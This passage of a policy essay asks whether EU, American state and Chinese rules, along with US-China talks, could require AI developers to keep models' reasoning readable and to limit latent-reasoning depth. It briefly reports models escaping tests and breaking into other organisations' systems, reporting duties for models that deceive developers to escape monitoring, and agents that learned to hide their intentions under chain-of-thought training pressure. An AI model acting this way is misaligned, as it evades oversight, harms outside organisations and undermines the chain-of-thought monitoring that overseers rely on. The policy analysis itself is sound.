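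The first cases are likely to concern AI that escaped from tests. In October the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic about incidents in which their models had broken into other organisations' systems. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that formal investigations could begin in December or January. The Commission said only that it was assessing the replies.

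The AI Act exempts research. Constantin (2026), in *'AI must remain under human direction'*, reported that lawyers disputed whether the Act applied to these incidents. People familiar with the planned investigations told Bloomberg that the companies may have failed to assess risks properly during internal research. If the Commission successfully argues that the Act applies, a future EU legibility rule might also cover some models that companies use in their own laboratories. If it fails, the rule would probably cover little beyond the models they sell in Europe.

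### Can a developer build a separate model for Europe?

Siegmann and Anderljung's *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (2022) was the first detailed forecast of how far EU AI rules would spread. They expected developers to apply a rule worldwide if complying meant changing something basic early in development. The alternative, which they called "early forking", was to split the product into two versions near the start, and the company would then have to maintain both.

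Suppose a developer earns $10 billion a year, including $2 billion in the EU, before paying for its models. Each model costs $1 billion a year to build and maintain. The EU allows only legible models, but the developer would earn more elsewhere with an opaque one.

| The developer's choice | Yearly profit if opacity adds 10% | Yearly profit if opacity adds 20% |
|---|---|---|
| One legible model everywhere | $9 billion | $9 billion |
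| A legible model in the EU and an opaque one elsewhere | $8.8 billion | $9.6 billion |
| One opaque model, not sold in the EU | $7.8 billion | $8.6 billion |

The EU's rule spreads if opacity adds less than 12.5%, because the extra earnings wouldn't pay for a second model. If a second model cost $3 billion a year, the rule would spread as long as opacity added less than 25%. Above that, the developer would give up the $2 billion it earns in Europe. So even when a second model is very expensive, the EU can't spread a rule that costs a developer more than the European market is worth.

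Offering latent reasoning in some markets but not others would be expensive because a model learns to reason that way during training. A developer would have to repeat much of that training for a European version. It might save money by building both versions from the same base model, but it would still have to test each one.

Varying recurrent depth between markets may be much cheaper. If a developer has trained a looped model to work with different numbers of loops, it could run the model with two loops in Europe and eight in the United States. If adjusting and testing the European version cost $50 million a year, the developer would gain from doing this if the extra loops raised its earnings elsewhere by more than about 0.6%. The EU could make this harder by limiting the maximum depth at which a model can usefully run, whatever depth the developer uses in Europe. The developer would then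 need a separate model for Europe.

The Commission estimated in 2021 that its proposed high-risk rules would add at most 6–10% to the cost of developing the AI they covered, while a study it had commissioned put the figure as high as 17%. If latent reasoning were ten times as efficient, as the median respondent in the IAPS survey guessed, banning it would raise costs by far more than either estimate, and the ban would be less likely to spread than the high-risk rules.

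Companies have kept AI products out of Europe when they disliked the rules or weren't sure how regulators would apply them. Google opened its Bard chatbot to most of the world in May 2023 but didn't launch it in the EU until July, after the Irish data protection authority had raised questions about privacy. In 2024 Meta withheld Llama models that could interpret images, complaining that European regulation was unpredictable. That year Apple also delayed its iPhone AI features in the EU, blaming competition law, and didn't release them there until April 2025. These disputes were mostly about privacy and competition, but a developer could respond to a legibility rule the same way.

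Internal use may be a bigger problem than withdrawal. A developer could run an opaque AI in California to design a legible product, then sell only the product in Europe. The Code is meant to cover this, since signatories agree to plan for risks from models they are "developing, making available on the market, and/or using". But a company that never puts a model on the EU market can argue that the Act doesn't apply to it, and that a voluntary code can't extend the law.

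### How the 2022 forecast has fared

Siegmann and Anderljung tentatively concluded that both companies and governments outside the EU would adopt parts of its AI rules. They were most confident about high-risk AI made by large American technology companies. Nobody can judge that forecast yet because the EU has delayed those rules.

They also thought that developers might follow EU rules for general-purpose models worldwide, and that lawmakers might add specific requirements for these models. Lawmakers did add them, and most of the leading American developers then signed the Code. This is weak evidence of a de facto effect, because Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had all published safety frameworks before the Code existed. The drafters may have copied the companies as much as the companies followed the EU.

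The evidence on governments is also mixed. South Korea's AI law, in force since January 2026, resembles the EU's in putting special duties on AI used for sensitive purposes. But the US government accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign the Code, according to Bertuzzi. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, suggested that the Code's safety chapter might shape what people around the world expect of frontier developers. The clearest sign of this may be that American state laws have much in common with the chapter.

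### Disclosure laws in American states

California, New York and Illinois have all passed laws for large frontier developers.

| Law | Takes effect | Main requirements |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | January 2026 | Publish a safety framework, report serious incidents within 15 days and protect whistleblowers |
| New York RAISE Act | January 2027 | Publish a safety framework and report serious incidents within 72 hours |
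| Illinois SB 315 | January 2027 | Similar duties, plus yearly independent audits from 2028 |

California's law covers developers' internal use of their own models more clearly than the AI Act does. Large developers must explain how they manage catastrophic risks from this use, including the risk that a model gets around oversight, and must regularly send the state summaries of their assessments. They must also report some incidents in which a model deceives them to escape monitoring. The law doesn't require them to keep a model's reasoning readable, although such deception may be harder to detect if the reasoning is unreadable.

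SB 53 also lets the state fine a large developer up to $1 million for breaking its own published framework. If OpenAI wrote a depth limit of 17,000 into its framework, California could enforce what had been a voluntary promise. OpenAI could still change the framework, but it would have to publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. Rivals would get some warning, which would help them make promises that depend on one another. But enforcement also gives developers a reason to keep their promises vague, and a $1 million fine is tiny compared with what they might gain from opaque AI.

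The thresholds could also leave out some efficient models. California's law covers models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. Suppose one model took 2 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations to train, and a developer uses an opaque design to match it with a tenth as many. California's law would not cover the new model, which would still be above the EU's threshold of 10<sup>25</sup>.

Siegmann and Anderljung foresaw that California might influence other American rules, and it has influenced other states. New York based the final version of its law partly on California's. The leading developers sell nationwide, so they can hardly avoid any of the three states, and they can use one published framework for all three.

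Federal politicians have tried to stop this spread. A budget bill in 2025 included a moratorium on state AI regulation, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 in July to remove it. That December, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to create a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and threatened to withhold some broadband funding from states whose laws his administration considered too burdensome. An executive order can't repeal a state law, and Illinois enacted its law seven months later. Congress could still replace the state laws with a weaker national rule, or apply their disclosure duties to the whole country.

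### The nearest thing to a legibility requirement

For general-purpose models, current law in the EU and these states requires developers to disclose information and manage risks. Developers don't have to make their AI legible, although the Code expects them to report when it becomes less legible.

The AI Act's postponed rules for high-risk AI go further. Makers must design such AI so that its users can interpret its output and its overseers can "properly understand" its relevant capacities and limitations. The Commission's original proposal said "fully understand". From December 2027, these rules should apply to AI that performs a safety function in a European power grid.

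These rules may not stop plan B, however. An engineer could know that the AI searches for combinations of switches, that it does well in ordinary weather and that its simulation leaves out lightning. That might count as understanding its capacities and limitations, even if the engineer had no idea why these nineteen changes worked together. The engineer might also meet the requirement to interpret the output just by knowing which switches to move.

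European standards bodies are writing the technical standards that will help companies show they comply with the high-risk rules. If those standards required an engineer to correctly predict a plan's effects before approving it, the EU would have something close to a legibility restriction for its power grids. Makers of grid software might then meet the same requirement abroad, since many sell the same product in several countries.

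## Would the United States and China accept the same rule?

A rule that spreads because companies want to sell in Europe doesn't cover the AI that a government keeps for its own use. The United States and China would accept the same legibility restriction only if each had its own reason to want readable AI.

Both governments have several reasons to want to know what AI systems will do. A government that controls what people may read wants to know what a chatbot will tell them. A government that supervises companies wants evidence of what their software does. Generals want machines to carry out the orders they gave, and every government wants to keep its own power grid running. These interests call for different kinds of checks. A censor can simply read a chatbot's answers, while a general or a grid operator may need to understand a plan before anyone acts on it.

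### What Chinese companies have to file

Since March 2022, China has regulated online services that use algorithms to generate, personalise or rank content, filter searches or schedule work, according to the law firm Han Kun's *Panorama of China's AI Regulations* (2026). Companies must explain the basic logic of their recommendations to users and let them turn personalisation off. They have to register their algorithms only if the service can influence public opinion or mobilise people.

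Bit Wise translates the filing rule in *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*, a 2024 article for the newsletter ChinaTalk. Within ten working days of launching a service, a company had to report its name, the type of service and algorithm, a self-assessment and the text it proposed to publish. It also had to assess the service's security. The filings go to the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator.

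The public sees very little of them. Sheehan and Du (2022), in *What China's Algorithm Registry Reveals about AI Governance*, found that the first 30 public filings were usually a single page with six short answers. The social network Weibo explained that it ranks trending searches by adding up their popularity in searches, discussions and shares, then multiplying the total by an "interaction rate coefficient". Sheehan and Du point out that someone who knew nothing about the algorithm could have guessed this.

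Companies must disclose more in the private part. Screenshots in the registry's user manual show that they must name each dataset they trained the algorithm on, give its source and declare any use of biometric or other personal information. They also upload their security self-assessment. Sheehan and Du found no sign that officials receive the code or direct access to the algorithm.

China extended the filing duty to AI-generated images, voices and text in January 2023, and to generative AI services that August. The wording hardly changed, but the practice became much stricter. Lawyers told Bit Wise that the original filing is largely a formality, but a company with a public chatbot must also give officials test accounts before launch. The officials or their contractors try out the model, and the company may have to retrain it several times before they are satisfied.

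Scholars disagree about whether China's registration requirement amounts to a licence. Angela Zhang cites lawyers who say that many companies only have to register, but Matt Sheehan argues that officials turned registration into licensing by withholding acceptance. Bit Wise's interviews support Sheehan's view for public chatbots. A company can't formally fail, but it can stay stuck in testing while its rivals launch.

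MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) and the CAC's *Announcement on Filed Generative AI Services* (2026) show how fast the registry has grown. The last column gives the number of products that use a model someone else has already filed. These products need only a local registration.

| Date | Generative AI services filed | Applications registered locally |
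|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | 190 | Not given |
| End of 2025 | 748 | 435 |
| 31 October 2026 | 1,245 | 955 |

Companies filed 497 services in the first ten months of 2026, more than in the whole of 2025. The latest batch included three services that run on phones and one designed to interact like a person. Apps must now display the name and filing number of the model they use. Officials also take action against companies after their products launch. *AI Monthly* (2026), published by the law firm Merits & Tree, reported in July that officials had dealt with more than 14,000 rule-breaking AI products in the first phase of one campaign.

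### Leverage more than understanding

Officials learn from this testing what a model says but not why. Under TC260-003, a technical standard that China issued in 2024, testers draw at least 1,000 questions from a larger bank, and a model passes this test if at least 90% of its answers are acceptable, whatever reasoning produced them. Officials may also struggle to judge how a model produces its answers. Sheehan and Du cite a report of a meeting at which staff from ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, had to use metaphors and simplified language to explain their algorithms to the CAC.

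The registry gives officials leverage because a company that needs the CAC's acceptance will answer a new question on the form. Beijing could therefore ask every developer for its model's opaque serial depth without first creating a regulator. Sheehan and Du expect officials to use the registry this way. China's early attempts to control the internet also looked clumsy, but officials gradually learned what to ask for and tightened the rules.

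The registry still wouldn't cover plan B, because an AI that switches power lines doesn't influence public opinion. China's 2023 rules also exempt generative AI that a company or research institute uses without offering it to the Chinese public. A developer could therefore run an opaque model for its own research without filing it.

China's interest in controlling chatbots' answers could even make their reasoning less trustworthy. In January 2025 The Guardian reported that DeepSeek's chatbot displayed its reasoning about free speech in China to a user, and then the text disappeared. If officials hold developers responsible for what appears in the reasoning, developers will train models to keep forbidden thoughts out of it. OpenAI's agents learned to hide their intentions when trained under similar pressure. Developers could instead leave the reasoning alone and hide it from the public, but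 the CAC would have to tolerate reasoning that it wouldn't allow in an answer.

### Readable reasoning in Chinese research

Chinese officials regard opacity as a safety problem. The *AI Safety Governance Framework*, which a national standards committee published in 2024, warned that people can't easily trace or correct the outputs of black-box systems. It also discussed the risk that future AI would escape human control. The framework called for developers to make AI more explainable, but it didn't commit China to keeping a model's reasoning in text.

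DeepSeek has given up a little performance for readability. In its 2025 paper on R1, it described an earlier model, R1-Zero, trained with rewards for correct answers and for putting its reasoning in a set format. R1-Zero reasoned well, but its reasoning mixed languages and was hard to read. For R1, DeepSeek added a reward for the share of words in the intended language. This slightly lowered performance in tests, but DeepSeek kept the reward because people preferred the result.

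DeepSeek rewarded its model for using one language in its chain of thought to help users, not monitors. This method puts direct pressure on the chain of thought, which the Frontier Model Forum advises developers to avoid. A reward for using one language is probably less harmful than a reward for sounding innocent, but a joint rule would have to specify which kinds of pressure developers could apply.

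Other researchers at Chinese companies are working on designs that need less text. In *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (2025), a team from ByteDance and several universities trained models that run the same layers up to four times. Models with 1.4 billion and 2.6 billion parameters matched the results of ordinary models with up to 12 billion. A country with restricted access to advanced chips would clearly benefit from getting more out of a small model. The Chinese government could therefore see a limit on depth as a second chip restriction, even if the same limit applied to Americans.

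### What Washington wants

In *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), the White House also noted that developers often can't explain why a language model produced a particular output, which makes advanced AI hard to use in defence. It proposed research into interpretability and control. In 2020 the Pentagon had already made "traceable" one of its five principles for AI. Under that principle, staff should have an appropriate understanding of how the technology works, and others should be able to audit its methods and data.

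A 2023 Pentagon directive on autonomous weapons added that trained operators should find the controls easy to understand. An officer could satisfy both requirements and still not know why a system had recommended a particular attack. The EU's high-risk rules have the same gap, but the Pentagon buys these systems and can write its own contracts, so it could require a readable plan without waiting for China or Congress.

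Its superiors worry more about losing the race. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who helps run the administration's AI policy, called China getting ahead the "biggest risk" in AI (Seth (2026), *America's 'biggest risk' on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*). In September he went further and said that if China pulled away on AI, "nothing else would matter" (*Bessent Says it Is Imperative For The U.S. To Win* (2026)). For someone who believes that, *g* in the two-developer example is close to its maximum, and a promise to comply is worth little without a way to detect cheating.

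Some members of Congress want stricter rules. A 2025 bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would make developers submit advanced models to the Energy Department for testing before deployment. In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed to ban superintelligent AI and systems with listed "precursor" traits, Reason reported. A tester with legal access to models could check their depth, but neither bill is mainly about whether people can follow a model's plans.

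### Three summits in 2026

The two governments have nevertheless talked about AI more than in previous years. At a summit in Beijing in May, they agreed to start new talks on AI safety. Chow (2026) reported in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* that former American officials valued the talks partly as a way to learn about China's advances and vulnerabilities. Chinese officials presumably know this, which gives them a reason to say little.

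On 20 September Bessent proposed a channel for the United States and China to warn each other of AI incidents. The proposal left out controls on chip exports, according to Stanciuc's *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (2026). Trump and Xi agreed to the channel in Washington that week, though CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) described no major breakthroughs. Trump said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve America's lead, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

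They met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Afterwards Bessent announced an agreement on military AI, reported in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Trump told reporters that he and Xi had also agreed to develop safety rules together, according to the Russian state agency Sputnik (2026). The official Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi Jinping Meets US President Trump* (2026), is more cautiously worded.

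| Subject | American statements | Official Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Human control | Humans should take part in any military decision that AI makes | The two countries should ensure that AI always stays under human control |
| Autonomous weapons | AI shouldn't take major military action autonomously | No mention |
| Safety rules | The leaders agreed to write them together | The two countries should communicate and coordinate more to prevent risks |

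Xi had said much the same about human control in September, so that part is settled Chinese policy rather than a concession. The military agreement may also be real, since official accounts of summits leave things out. But Bessent described it in two ways, once as covering any military decision and once as covering only "major" ones. Under the second version, an army could run thousands of smaller operations that the first would forbid.

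A person can take part in a decision without understanding it. An officer who approves a plan because a simulation gave it a high score has taken part, and neither the United States nor China has publicly asked for more than that.

The less dramatic parts of the talks could move them closer to legibility. Bessent expects the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. They could start with the published tests of monitorability, which reveal nothing about either country's best models. The alert channel would also be more useful if the country sending a warning could read what its model had been doing. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) notes that public statements do not yet specify who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert.

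### Paris, Shanghai and the United Nations

Wider agreements have gone ahead without the United States, China or both. On 9 November 2026, six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral signed, but the United States, China, Google and Meta did not (Stanciuc, 2026, *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*). Signatories promised to provide ways to shut AI down, allow outside testing "where appropriate" and share alerts about serious incidents. CeSIA, a French safety group, complained that the text is too weak.

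Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) acknowledges that no state, company or international organisation can manage all the risks alone, so the absence of the two leading AI powers is a serious weakness. Like Microsoft's draft code, the promise of a shutdown mechanism falls short of requiring AI plans that people can understand.

Two weeks later António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, called on countries to develop a global framework for AI risks within a year, with independent oversight. His proposal has no signatories. The United States has been hostile to UN control. In September 2025 the White House adviser Michael Kratsios told the Security Council that the United States rejected all efforts by international bodies to assert "centralized control" over AI. China says it wants the UN to play a central role. It has also promoted a World AI Cooperation Organization,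 and countries signed the organization's founding agreement in Shanghai in July 2026.

So a bilateral rule may have to come first. Scher and colleagues reached a similar conclusion for their draft treaty on superintelligence, which would put the United States and China in charge of an executive council and add other members later. They estimated in 2025 that if only the United States paused, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries paused but did not enforce the pause elsewhere, the next competitor would probably need a couple of years to catch up. They also admitted that the political will for such a treaty didn't exist.

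Opaque designs might be worth 20 months of growth in computing power, which is much longer than the six-month gap between the two countries' models. A lead in models isn't the same as a lead in computing, but the country behind could hope to overtake its rival by breaking a legibility restriction. The leader would know that, and would probably insist on stricter inspections than the other side wanted to accept.

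### The military exemption

Both governments would probably ask to exempt their armed forces from the rule. The EU's AI Act offers a precedent, as it exempts AI that governments use exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. An exemption would spare both governments from opening secret laboratories to inspectors and make an agreement much easier to sign.

A military exemption could also remove most of the agreement's value. Suppose a country has 100,000 chips running legible AI for civilians and 10,000 in an exempt military laboratory. If opaque AI were ten times as efficient, the laboratory could do as much work as all the civilian chips together. It could use that capacity to design better civilian models, which might then pass inspection. The rival would have to assume this was happening, because it couldn't inspect the laboratory.

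A narrower exemption would cover what an army does with AI but not how developers build the models. The Pentagon could keep its battle plans secret and still buy only models within an agreed depth limit. An inspector would have to confirm a model's depth without seeing the plans, perhaps in a sealed facility. Neither army would easily trust a facility that contained the other side's hardware.

### Copied reasoning and open models

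A commercial dispute would complicate civilian inspections. On 8 September 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation, or training a model on a stronger model's outputs. In talks that July, Chinese officials had defended distillation as a standard technique, Reuters reported. Distillation is common and not illegal in itself, but American developers' terms forbid customers from using it to build competing models.

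The two sides also disagree about how much distillation has helped Chinese models. One American official told Reuters that the US government sees it as the main reason those models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

The dispute gives American developers another reason to withhold written reasoning from any inspector who might pass it on to China. They may also see an advantage in latent reasoning, which leaves no text for a rival to copy. That advantage grows as Chinese companies get better at distillation.

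Chinese developers publish the weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves, for many of their models. This makes part of the checking easy, because anyone can calculate the depth of an open DeepSeek model, while outsiders have to rely on OpenAI to report Astra's. A depth limit would therefore require American companies to reveal information that Chinese companies already publish for many of their models.

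But a developer that publishes its weights can't control what others do with them. In February 2025 the American company Perplexity released a version of DeepSeek's R1 that it had retrained to answer questions the original avoided for political reasons. Someone could also retrain a model to write down less of its reasoning. Changing a model's depth takes more work, but *Teaching Pretrained Language Models to Think Deeper with Retrofitted Recurrence* (2025) showed that researchers can add loops to an existing model with further training.

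A rule could hold whoever alters a model responsible for the new version. That would work for a company such as Perplexity, which has an address and customers, but not for an anonymous group in a third country. The two governments would have to either accept that the rule wouldn't work against such groups or restrict open models. China would lose more from a restriction, since open models are one of the main ways its companies win users abroad.

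### A narrower rule for nuclear weapons

The two countries have already agreed that humans should maintain control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, where the danger is clearest. Joe Biden and Xi affirmed this in Lima in November 2024. Unlike the military agreement that Bessent announced in 2026, this one appeared in both governments' accounts of the meeting. It set up no inspections, and it doesn't cover the warnings and analysis that a leader relies on to make that decision.

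In September 1983 a Soviet satellite system reported that the United States had launched five missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, judged the warning false, partly because he thought a real attack would involve far more missiles and ground radar showed nothing. Petrov could question the warning because he could see what it consisted of. If an opaque AI had reported only that an attack was 97% likely, he would have had much less information to judge it by.

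The United States and China could extend the 2024 statement to require that an officer be able to understand any AI assessment used in a nuclear decision. Neither could check the other's command bunkers, but that may matter less here than elsewhere because each has a strong reason to keep its own system understandable whatever its rival does. A country that acts on a false alarm from its warning system may start a war that destroys it. That reason would weaken if generals came to believe that an opaque system could detect a real attack several minutes sooner.
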